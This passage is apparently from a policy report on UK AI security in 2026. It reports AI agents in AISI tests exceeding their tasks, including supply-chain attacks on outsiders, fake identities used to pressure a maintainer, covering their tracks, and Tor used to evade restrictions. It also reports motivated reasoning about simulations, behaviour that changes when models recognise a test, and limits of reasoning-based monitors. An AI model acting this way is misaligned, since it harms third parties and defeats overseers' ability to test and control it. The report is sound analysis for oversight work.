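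The speed of recruitment is a related worry. Google admitted more than 650 members to Fairwind in the 27 days after opening it, an average of about 24 a day. It may have vetted many of them beforehand, but if it did not, the checks were probably fairly light.

An intruder would presumably be using Argon on Google's computers, not a copy of it, so Google could close the account once it noticed the intrusion. That might take a while, because an intruder searching for vulnerabilities would look like a Fairwind member doing the same work legitimately. The monitors that stop Argon from exceeding its user's intentions would be of limited use against an intruder who intended harm.

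AISI usually tests safeguards by counting the hours an expert needs to get past them. That test cannot measure this risk because Fairwind members have no cyber safeguards to get past. Protection depends instead on how well Google chooses members and watches their accounts.

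## Models that act beyond a test, and what test results can show

Like Google's Fairwind members, AISI uses models with their cyber safeguards switched off. In July 2026 it found that such a model can do damage without an intruder controlling it. During a routine cyber test, AI agents acted on the open internet against real people and organisations unconnected to the test.

### The incident of July 2026

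AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an older one. According to its *Incident Report*, it ran seven models on them a total of 122 times, using machines that kept the agents away from its other systems. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity. Both choices were common among testers of frontier models.

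In 10 of the runs, or about 8 per cent, an agent went beyond its task and acted against outsiders. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3 per cent). The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

These percentages are poor estimates of how often each model would do it again, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It included instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

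The most serious episode was an attempted supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or a supplier they trust. Mythos 5 chose an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, and submitted a change containing malicious code. The change needed approval from one of the project's maintainers. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used these to pressure one maintainer. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent people messages and files designed to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

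The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment built for that purpose. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the first alert, on the morning of 28 July. The agents had started about three days earlier, on Saturday 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected them because one agent had used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get round restrictions on GitHub. An agent that did not use Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer.

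Developers have had similar incidents, including four that Anthropic found in cyber tests of its Claude models. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show how powerful the developers' new tools were. That is hard to believe of AISI's incident, because AISI has no product to sell and the incident made it pause its riskiest tests.

### Causes and changes

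AISI had deliberately given the agents a way onto the internet, so they did not break out of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep a tested model from affecting anything outside it. AISI had judged the risk of doing this acceptable with earlier models, and admitted that it did not reassess that risk quickly enough as models improved.

In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended, so the mistake explains only part of the behaviour. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary for models whose developers had trained them to behave well.

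By 1 October, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had made the three changes it promised after the incident. Its staff must now justify giving a model internet access, which used to be the default on cyber ranges, and they control more finely what an agent can reach. They monitor tests in real time so that they can flag or block actions. They also design each test on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its task, and check that the intended solution works. AISI described these changes as a first phase.

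Tighter limits make the tests less realistic, because real attackers have internet access. But both Astra models solved the Zero Energy range without it, so the limits have not stopped AISI from finding dangerous abilities.

### Replaying the attack

AISI then tried to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked. It worked closely with Anthropic and arranged to share the transcripts with METR for an independent review, which was sensible because AISI was investigating its own mistake.

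A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks the software around it regularly condenses the work so far into a summary, and the model continues from there. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which AISI published on 23 October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rewrote the summary from the point just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code.

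First they removed wording that misleadingly described real people as "personas" or as part of a simulation. Then they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. They let the model continue from the new summary for up to 50 steps, while a simulator without internet access made up realistic responses to its commands. Separately, they asked the model direct questions, such as whether the attack would harm a real person. They ran 25 samples at each of nine levels, from no added information to all 16 pieces.

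The added information changed what Mythos 5 answered but not what it did. With about four pieces in the summary, it answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and outside its task. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 samples. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so not every sample ended with a completed one.)

Telling the model directly not to attack made far more difference. When the researchers added a section with that instruction, Mythos 5 went ahead in only 3 of 25 samples (12 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 30 per cent). This is useful to anyone who writes instructions for agents. It is also worrying, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent must not do, and training a model to behave well is meant to make such a list unnecessary.

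Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they also answered that real people would be harmed. The six were Anthropic's Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The seventh, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

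### The reasons the models gave

The researchers also read the models' chains of thought. Depending on the model, harm to real people or systems came up in 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which it attacked. When harm came up, the chain of thought often went on to state that the target or the surroundings were simulated.

Mythos 5's arguments for this were often bad. When the researchers asked it whether the maintainer was real, 90 per cent of its answers cited a file called CLAUDE.md, which gives instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant, as a sign that the test's designers had planted an AI agent. But many human programmers use the assistant. In 12 per cent of answers, Mythos 5 argued that a date in 2026 showed that its surroundings were artificial, though Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

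Mythos 5 also made a circular argument. It reasoned that responsible designers would never make a challenge depend on attacking a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a stranger. That conclusion follows only if attacking the maintainer was the intended solution.

Järviniemi and colleagues think this is evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches the conclusion that lets it finish its task. They argue that a lack of ability does not explain the invalid arguments, because Mythos 5 produced more of them than less capable Anthropic models did. They also point out that every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect that training which rewards completed tasks may favour this kind of reasoning, but they do not know enough about how Anthropic trained the model to test this.

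The first ground seems stronger than the second. The researchers knew that the maintainer was real, and people tend to examine a poor argument more critically when it supports a wrong answer than when it supports the right one. So the researchers may have missed some bad arguments that the maintainer was real.

### Results for other models, including GPT-6 Astra

The replays all started from one unusual situation, so AISI generated 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. Each scenario began with a summary of earlier failed attempts and included a difficult cyber challenge and a target the model was allowed to attack. AISI then counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge.

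| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
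| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it met or expected practical difficulties. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone further, and OpenAI's next models did. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because 153 of its 200 runs reached the text limit before the step limit.

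AISI had published a separate study of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI released the model. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) put the rate at 29 per cent, close to the later figure. In these simulations, Astra sometimes made harmless contributions to a project before its malicious one, and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The researchers had turned off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, which they thought would probably have blocked much of this behaviour.

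The percentages below come from a closer look at the 10 scenarios that had most often led Astra to misbehave in early testing, so they are higher than they would be for all 100. Astra asked its operator for permission to do something specific in 82 per cent of runs. No human was there to answer, and the software sent a standard message telling Astra to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44 per cent of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automatic.

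GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission. Astra behaved better in that respect, but asking protects nobody if an automatic reply always tells the agent to carry on. Such replies are standard in tests of agents, including AISI's, but would be a bad choice for any company that lets an agent work unattended.

As with Mythos 5, a plain instruction greatly reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. When the researchers added one sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the number of runs with the most serious behaviour fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49.

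### If the model thinks it is in a simulation

Whether a model believes its surroundings are real matters little in a test of ability. If GPT-6.2 Astra breaks into the Zero Energy range, it has the skill to do so, whether or not it believes the network belongs to a real company. The belief matters more in a test of behaviour, because a model might attack a person it believes is fictional but leave the same person alone in real use.

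This problem is most serious for GPT-6 Astra. In 89 per cent of its runs, its reasoning contained the correct statement that the responses to its commands were fabricated. The figure was 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10 per cent for the other models.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that Astra attacks at rate *a* when it thinks its surroundings are fake and at rate *b* when it thinks they are real, and that *s* is the share of runs in which it thinks they are fake. The rate that AISI observes is then:

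*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*

AISI observed an attack rate of 0.32, with *s* at 0.89. If Astra's view of its surroundings makes no difference, *a* and *b* are both 0.32, and it would attack in 32 per cent of real challenges with the same set-up. If it attacks only when it thinks everything is fake, *b* is 0 and *a* is about 0.36. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI has reported signs of such thinking in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic from real use. At that rate, Astra would attack in only about 0.3 per cent of comparable real tasks. AISI's result is consistent with 0.3 per cent, 32 per cent or anything in between.

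The calculation simplifies Astra's behaviour, because Astra often described the same target as real at one point and simulated at another. AISI has tried to reduce the problem by making its simulations more convincing. For example, it gave the simulating model tools for details that model tended to get wrong, and let it go back and fix mistakes the tested model had noticed. The results in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra came from an earlier, less realistic version of the test.

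### An artefact of the test, or bad judgement?

There is a reasonable case that the behaviour was an artefact of the testing. AISI gave the models a hacking task, removed the filters that would normally stop them and, in July, sometimes gave them instructions that made the task seem impossible by legitimate means. Cyber challenges often contain imitation websites and invented people, so a model could plausibly mistake a stranger's account for part of the exercise. AISI's technical report, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), described the targets as "what were, in practice, real people and organisations", which leaves open whether the model took them to be real.

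AISI nevertheless treats the behaviour as evidence of bad judgement, mainly because Mythos 5 stated in July that a real maintainer was simulated. A model's statement that its target is simulated is therefore weak evidence that it is. In the replays, Mythos 5 often gave this explanation without good grounds, and OpenAI's figure suggests that models occasionally reason this way in real use too. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault in the model even when its reasoning mentions a simulation. Souly and colleagues add that an attack on a forbidden target breaks the model's instructions whether or not the target exists.

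AISI's reading is more convincing, partly because attacking a real maintainer may harm everybody who uses the software, while sparing a fictional one may only mean failing a test. An agent with good judgement would therefore hold back unless it were almost certain that the maintainer was fictional, but Astra frequently attacked when its reasoning expressed substantial doubt. It was also sometimes wrong about the evidence. In one case it decided that a string was artificial because it was 63 characters long instead of 64, but it had miscounted.

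However, all this evidence comes from difficult hacking tasks, and most of it from models without their usual safeguards. It shows that several leading models can judge badly under those conditions, but it can't be used to estimate how often an agent would do something similar while booking travel or sorting invoices, and AISI does not claim that it can.

### If the model recognises a test of its behaviour

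A model can also mislead testers in the opposite direction. If it recognises that someone is checking its behaviour, it may behave better than it otherwise would.

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 look much safer in AISI's scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs, and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that the challenge was testing their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had become better behaved or better at spotting tests.

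This is a serious problem for a government that wants an independent assessment of a model. A high rate of attacks is a clear warning, but a low rate could now mean either that the model is safe or that it has recognised the test. The AI Security Institute (AISI) also can't easily hide its identity from a model. In April, it put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to conceal where the agent was running. The agent still identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

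Developers could instead monitor how models behave in real use. But many monitoring systems rely on a model's written reasoning, and motivated reasoning can make an attack sound legitimate. Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the company's incidents for that reason. Monitors that also check a model's actions, as Google's do for Argon, should miss fewer of these attacks. In December, AISI reported that frontier models were becoming harder to oversee.

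### AISI's October priorities and the directors' letter

In its paper of 12 October, the AI Security Institute wrote that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems, and that risks were now emerging earlier, while companies were still developing their models. To close this gap, it wanted to work out new technical practices and controls with developers and other technical bodies.

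The July incident illustrates a risk that does not depend on public release. It came from agents working inside a research organisation with special access, and AISI concluded that harm could come from such agents as well as from people who misuse publicly available models. Pre-release testing does little to reduce this risk, because a developer may use a model internally before AISI receives it. AISI's own new rules on internet access and live monitoring would be a sensible starting point for developers' laboratories too.

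On 29 November, the directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, set out their concerns in a four-page letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who published it the next day. He also read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, which questions the Prime Minister on behalf of the Commons. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes the transcript.

In the first passage, the directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that evidence showed this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. In the second, they warned that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", with potentially significant harm, though they said they were "highly uncertain" about this too. According to The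 Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems.

The passages that Burnham read out contain a warning and no specific request. His response was to call on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). He gave the committee four principles for the talks:

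- people must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong, and intervene
- developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks, possibly from inside their laboratories
- governments should aim for the greatest benefit from AI while they reduce its risks

The proposal to put experts inside the laboratories fits AISI's evidence best. They could examine a model before pre-release testing and see how it behaves in real work, where there are fewer signs of a simulation. But developers would have to let them report what they found. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

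## The warning that UK cyber defences will probably be breached

On 12 October, Narayan said, "It seems likely, if not inevitable, that our own cyber defences will be breached." Even a perfect test can only show ministers what a model can do, and does not repair the computers that the model might attack.

### What Narayan predicted

Narayan was talking about the OpenAI agent that had got into Australia's Medicare portal, according to Rediff's *UK AI Minister Kanishka Narayan Issues Stark Warning On Cyber Risks* (2026). "Our own" therefore contrasts Britain with Australia, and the most natural reading is that an AI system will get into British government computers as one did in Australia. Narayan did not say in that sentence who would do it, which systems they would enter or when. He also stopped short of certainty, since "if not inevitable" normally means "and perhaps even inevitable".

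Journalists reported the warning differently. Bot Mutiny, relaying the Guardian, wrote that Narayan expected an AI-driven breach like the Australian one. Ingham reported it as a warning that a "major" attack was "inevitable". Collins (2026) kept the weaker word "likely" in *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. In his written statement to Parliament that day, Narayan did not forecast a breach. He wrote only that the country must prepare for the "possibility" of serious incidents in which AI agents act beyond their instructions.

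Narayan had been moving towards the warning for some weeks. *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that he was asked at Labour's annual conference whether AI could cause human extinction. He said that he took such warnings seriously but was much more focused on a general rise in cyber risk. "You have to harden and build your defenses," he said, because testing was "good but clearly insufficient", a notable admission from the minister responsible for AISI.

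On 3 November he went further, telling a Bloomberg event in London that "a cyber breach incident is extremely likely in the UK" (Stan, 2026, *UK AI minister says a serious cyber breach is ‘extremely likely’*). His warning now covered private companies as well as the public sector.

| Date in 2026 | Occasion | How likely | What he expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late September | Labour conference | No estimate | A general rise in cyber risk |
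| 12 October | Speech at Imperial College | "Likely, if not inevitable" | A breach of "our own cyber defences" |
| 12 October | Statement to Parliament | A "possibility" | Serious incidents involving AI agents |
| 3 November | Bloomberg event | "Extremely likely" | A breach in the public sector and another in the private sector |

The November version sounds stronger than it is. The words "serious" and "soon" appear in Stan's account of the remarks but not in the sentence quoted from Narayan. Without them, he predicted something that happens to British companies regularly. The October version is more informative if read as a forecast about government systems.

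### People who use AI to attack

A criminal or foreign spy could use AI tools to break into a government department, or an AI agent given a harmless job could break in without being told to. Narayan listed these risks separately in September and in his statement to Parliament, but a phrase such as "AI-powered cyberattack" covers both.

The difference matters most for how to respond to a breach. The police can look for a criminal, and a government can threaten or punish a hostile state. But if an AI agent breaks in without being asked to, nobody meant to attack, and the people responsible for the agent may not know that it happened. Repairing the flaw that let the intruder in would help in both cases.

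The evidence of deliberate attacks comes mostly from security agencies. On 22 June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published a joint warning to leaders of organisations, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). The agencies state that AI is increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks, and that frontier models will transform both attack and defence within months.

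By November the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in attacks in which people had used AI, according to *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026). The agency stressed that these attacks did not exploit new kinds of weakness and that organisations needed to take basic security measures. So far, AI seems mainly to be making familiar attacks faster and cheaper. The NCSC also warned that month that Britain should be ready for AI-enabled attacks on its critical infrastructure within two years, according to Internetua, a Ukrainian news site.

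On 26 November, 45 days after Narayan's speech, a cyber-attack hit the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), Britain's biggest-spending department, which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits. The DWP took its online services down as a precaution, but payments continued. Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, was back online by 2 December, while the services for pensions and personal independence payments were still down, according to Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*.

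Burnham told the Liaison Committee on 30 November that the speed and nature of the activity indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. Later in the same answer he said the government was "confirming" it. Downing Street said only that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" it. Martin noted that Burnham did not describe the attack or say whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the intrusion itself. The government has not named a suspect or said which agency assessed the role of AI.

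Speed alone is fairly weak evidence, because attackers were using ordinary automated tools long before AI agents existed. The investigators may well have better evidence that they cannot publish. Canada's government made a similar claim about its own networks on the same day, and KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026) pointed out that neither government had shown how it knew.

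Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, told the Commons that his department believed the attack was deliberate and malicious. If that is right, a person was behind it, even if an AI agent did all the technical work.

### Agents that break in without being told to

The Medicare case is the clearest example of an agent breaking in by itself. *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that it happened on 18 June, during a test run of an experimental model. OpenAI said that the agent had accessed aggregate statistics and file names, and that the company had no indication that the agent had reached anyone's personal details.

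iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent* reported that the agent had accessed "public and non-public files". Carrillo wrote that OpenAI accepted that its models "took actions we did not intend". White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* called the incident the first publicly disclosed case of an AI agent getting into a government website without a human telling it to.

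The intrusion appears to have done little harm, but OpenAI did not email the Australian department about it until 10 September, 12 weeks later. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, called the breach "unacceptable" and complained to Sam Altman about the late disclosure, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026). Officials in Canberra also delayed, according to emails and texts obtained for Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

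Hollingworth also reported in September that three other government systems might have been compromised. By his October speech, Narayan could cite the Australian government's view that there was "no evidence of wider compromise". Investigators had presumably made progress by then, but in the first weeks after a similar breach, Britain would face the same uncertainty about how far it had spread.

Several other developers have found that their models broke into real systems during cyber tests:

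- Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.
- Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026).
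- Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026), and Google confirmed that this had happened during tests.

OpenAI's models also escaped from a test environment in the summer and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The agents in AISI's own July incident attacked outsiders too. These cases make it hard to blame a single careless company or badly trained model.

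These incidents are weaker evidence about everyday use. In the cyber tests, somebody had asked the model to hack something, and it attacked the wrong target. The Australian case is more worrying because the task had nothing to do with hacking. But that agent was also an experimental model on a test run, and there is no publicly known case of an ordinary customer's agent breaching a government system in a similar way. For now, the risk to Britain from agents that break in unasked depends a good deal on how carefully a few developers run their tests. Most of those developers are abroad, but their agents can still reach British systems over the internet.

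The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* says the OpenAI model hacked a government "of its own volition". That phrase suggests more purpose than anyone has shown. The title better describes the problem for governments, because their usual responses to an intrusion assume that somebody intended it.

### Evidence for the forecast

AISI's tests are the most direct evidence that breaches are becoming easier. The length of cyber tasks that models can complete has grown fast, and by November both Astra models could get through the Zero Energy range without human help. The range had no security staff to catch the models, but some real organisations also have none monitoring their systems at night.

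Organisations that track security flaws had recorded more than 100,000 in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to the French technology site Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

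A rise in recorded flaws is partly good news, because most of the flaws already existed and nobody can repair a flaw until someone finds it. The British government's AI trials found flaws that an attacker with a similar model could perhaps have found first. The danger lies in the time between discovery and repair. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reported VulnCheck's count of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed and had reported another 4,866 to the people who maintain the software, so only about 4 per cent had a recorded fix. Some maintainers may have repaired flaws without telling anyone, but a gap that large probably means many flaws are still open.

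The newest evidence is from 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They see no immediate threat to the public, but have brought forward their own move to newer "post-quantum" standards and now plan to complete it in the first half of 2027. Cryptographers designed these standards to resist future quantum computers, and the weaknesses do not affect them.

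The NCSC confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The NCSC also saw no immediate threat. The companies had told the US government first, and the NCSC learned of the discovery from the United States.

Unlike a flaw in one program, a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm can affect many unrelated systems that rely on it to keep messages secret or to prove who sent them. A department could therefore install every software update and still be exposed, and replacing an algorithm across a government can take years. The disclosure adds little to the chance of a breach this winter, because the methods are secret and the companies did not release the models, but it adds more to the risk over the next few years. Two companies made such discoveries independently, so a third could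 too, and might not tell anyone.

### Reasons not to read too much into it

Serious breaches of British systems happened well before AI agents could have caused them. The WannaCry attack of 2017 disrupted at least a third of NHS trusts in England, so a prediction in 2016 that British defences would probably be breached would have been correct within a year. Hackers got into the Electoral Commission's systems in August 2021, had access to copies of the electoral registers, and went unnoticed until October 2022.

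Narayan's forecast also has no date and no threshold for what counts as a breach, which makes it very hard to prove wrong. Suppose the chance of a serious breach of a government department stayed at 20 per cent a year. The chance of at least one within ten years would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. A breach would then be "likely, if not inevitable" over the decade, though unlikely in the coming year, even if AI had not raised the risk.

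The share of recorded vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent, according to Clubic. Many new flaws are being recorded, but attackers have not developed as many new methods, and defenders can still remove much of the danger by repairing the right few flaws first.

The stable share is a good argument against panic, but it does not show that the risk has stayed the same. If the total number of flaws doubles and the share stays the same, the number exploited also doubles. On Clubic's figures, that would be about 1,400 so far in 2026, compared with 700 or fewer in 2025. The count could still rise, because attackers may take months to exploit some of the flaws recorded this autumn.

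The forecast is almost certainly correct if it means only that somebody will get past some British defence. The stronger claim, that AI is making a serious breach of government systems more likely in any given year, is probably also right. The NCSC's reports, AISI's tests and the number of exploited flaws all support it, but none of them shows how much more likely such a breach is, and Narayan didn't say.

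### What officials said about readiness

Officials have been unusually frank about how poorly prepared Britain is. Narayan said in November that neither the government nor businesses were ready for the breach he expected. Stan reported that a few hours earlier Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, had called British companies "willfully blind" to threats from Russia, Iran and China. In January, the government had admitted that its long-standing approach to its own cyber security had failed. Martin wrote that the government had also dropped a target of protecting every government organisation from known vulnerabilities by 2030, because it could not meet that target.

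After the attack on the DWP, Lucy Powell, the education secretary, warned on 29 November that attacks on departments could become "potentially more frequent" (The News International, *UK senior minister warns of risk of more cyber-attacks*, 2026). The next day Burnham ordered an urgent investigation into the attack and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The review would have been more useful in October, when a member of his cabinet announced that a breach was likely.

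Narayan himself answered in November by pointing to AISI and its extra funding. That is hard to reconcile with his statement in September that testing was insufficient. He also would not say how long AISI would keep its early access to American models, telling the audience that "nothing is a particular guarantee in the world of AI."

Ingham reported that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, also wanted more testing, amid concern about threats to the financial system. The concern is sensible, because banks depend so heavily on one another's payments that trouble at one can spread quickly. The Bank of England already has a scheme, CBEST, in which hired experts attack a financial firm's live systems to find its weak points. The people who run such exercises would learn from tests of the models what kind of attacker to imitate, though the banks would still have to fix any weaknesses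 the exercises found.

### What would confirm the warning

Narayan gave no date or threshold for his October forecast, so a fair test has to supply both. A reasonable version would be that, by the end of 2027, an intruder gets into a system belonging to a British public body or essential service, and investigators conclude that AI did a significant part of the work. Failed attempts and shutdowns that officials ordered as a precaution would not count. Confirming the narrower reading, that Britain will have its own Medicare case, would also require investigators to find that nobody had told the agent to break in.

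The attack on the DWP nearly meets the broader test. Some newspapers called it a major breach, but the department described "an attempt to gain unauthorized access to our systems", according to CBS News' *Cyberattack hits U.K. work and pensions department, some systems still offline* (2026). The department has found no evidence that the attackers took customers' data, although some of the affected systems held personal information. The attackers may have got in and found nothing, got in and left few traces, or never got past the outer defences. If Burnham's investigation finds that they did get in, and the government publishes its reasons for blaming AI, Narayan's warning will have come true in less than seven weeks.

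The attack on the DWP would not be the breach Narayan described in his speech. It was apparently deliberate, whereas the Australian agent was looking up what the country spends on medicines.

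## Using AI to find and fix weaknesses in government systems

The models that make a breach more likely can also help prevent one. According to Chapman (2026), in *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*, the Government Cyber Unit's Project Dromos is using them to search departments' software for flaws. Narayan calls this work "frontier AI hardening", which means using the models to make systems more difficult to attack. The UK Government put Bella Powell, its chief information security officer, in charge of the unit.

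### From a suspected flaw to a repair

*When AI Leaves the Lab*, a June 2026 case study by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, gives the fullest account of the method. The centre, a partnership between the NCSC and DSIT, held weekly hackathons (events at which programmers work together on a problem) where teams from nine government organisations worked with specialists from AISI and the NCSC. The centre gave the teams access to AI models, let them build their own tools and developed whatever worked best each week.

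One team put each code repository, which stores a program's code and change history, through six AI stages: triage, validator, auditor, tracer, judge and summary. Each stage read and challenged the previous one's work. In one case, an agent lowered its rating of a flaw after finding that a backup mechanism was in place. A team member then checked every line, confirmed that the flaw was really exposed and dealt with false alarms.

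Another team first ran ordinary scanning programs, which search for familiar problems such as passwords left in code. The model used the results as starting points for reading the code, looked for ways to combine several flaws into one attack, and checked which findings were valid. A third group turned an audit of hundreds of services into five "Claude Skills", reusable instructions for Anthropic's models, so that other staff could repeat it the same way.

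The Skills show that at least one department used Claude, but the centre did not list the models. It mentioned Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 only as examples of recent progress.

The main safeguards were human checks and the use of public code only. Departments publish most new code by default, after checking it for sensitive material, so they could share it with an AI company with little further review. Departments confirmed and fixed the flaws through their usual procedures.

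### A comment that could run as a program

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre described in detail one critical flaw in the automated tasks attached to the code of an important digital service on GitHub. GitHub has protections against running such tasks for strangers who propose changes to the code, but the protections did not cover comments, and a comment on somebody else's proposal could start these tasks.

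The automated task copied text from the comment into its own settings and ran it. An outsider who hid a command in a comment could run it on the machine, steal the digital keys stored there and perhaps alter the service's code. That could have led to a supply-chain attack on the service's users. An attacker exploiting a flaw like this one might not have needed a maintainer's approval, which Mythos 5 needed for its malicious code in AISI's July incident and did not get.

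The case also shows why a model can be better than a scanner at this work. Each step looks fairly harmless on its own, and the danger becomes clear only when someone follows the comment from one step to the next. The centre found that models could trace flaws across the boundaries between services, which traditional scanners cannot do.

In December, as Chapman noted, the press reported a flaw that could have let an outsider run malicious code on an unnamed government service. This may well be the same flaw.

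### Detecting attacks

Narayan told Parliament about two pilots, which he jointly credited with finding flaws and "helping organisations detect advanced cyber threats". The simplest reading is that one pilot looked for flaws and the other for attacks. The second pilot could also be the second round of hackathons that the centre planned in June, in which case either pilot could have included detection.

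The government has published almost nothing about the detection work, and has not said how it was done or how many attacks it found. Canada has published more about a similar pilot, in which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security used several AI agents to turn public reports of attackers' methods into detection rules. Such a rule might raise an alarm when one account logs in from two countries within an hour. The agents draft rules, look for gaps and test the results against data, while human analysts remain responsible for the decisions.

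Testing detection rules matters because real attacks are rare. If a department has a million log-ins a day and a rule wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of them, staff will get 1,000 false alarms a day and could easily overlook a real intruder.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI used an autonomous agent to attack its own research platform. A basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the agent's activity as a security event, but a more advanced one detected some of it, such as repeated attempts to take on other credentials. A department with only a basic system would probably gain a good deal from better detection.

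### What the figures leave out

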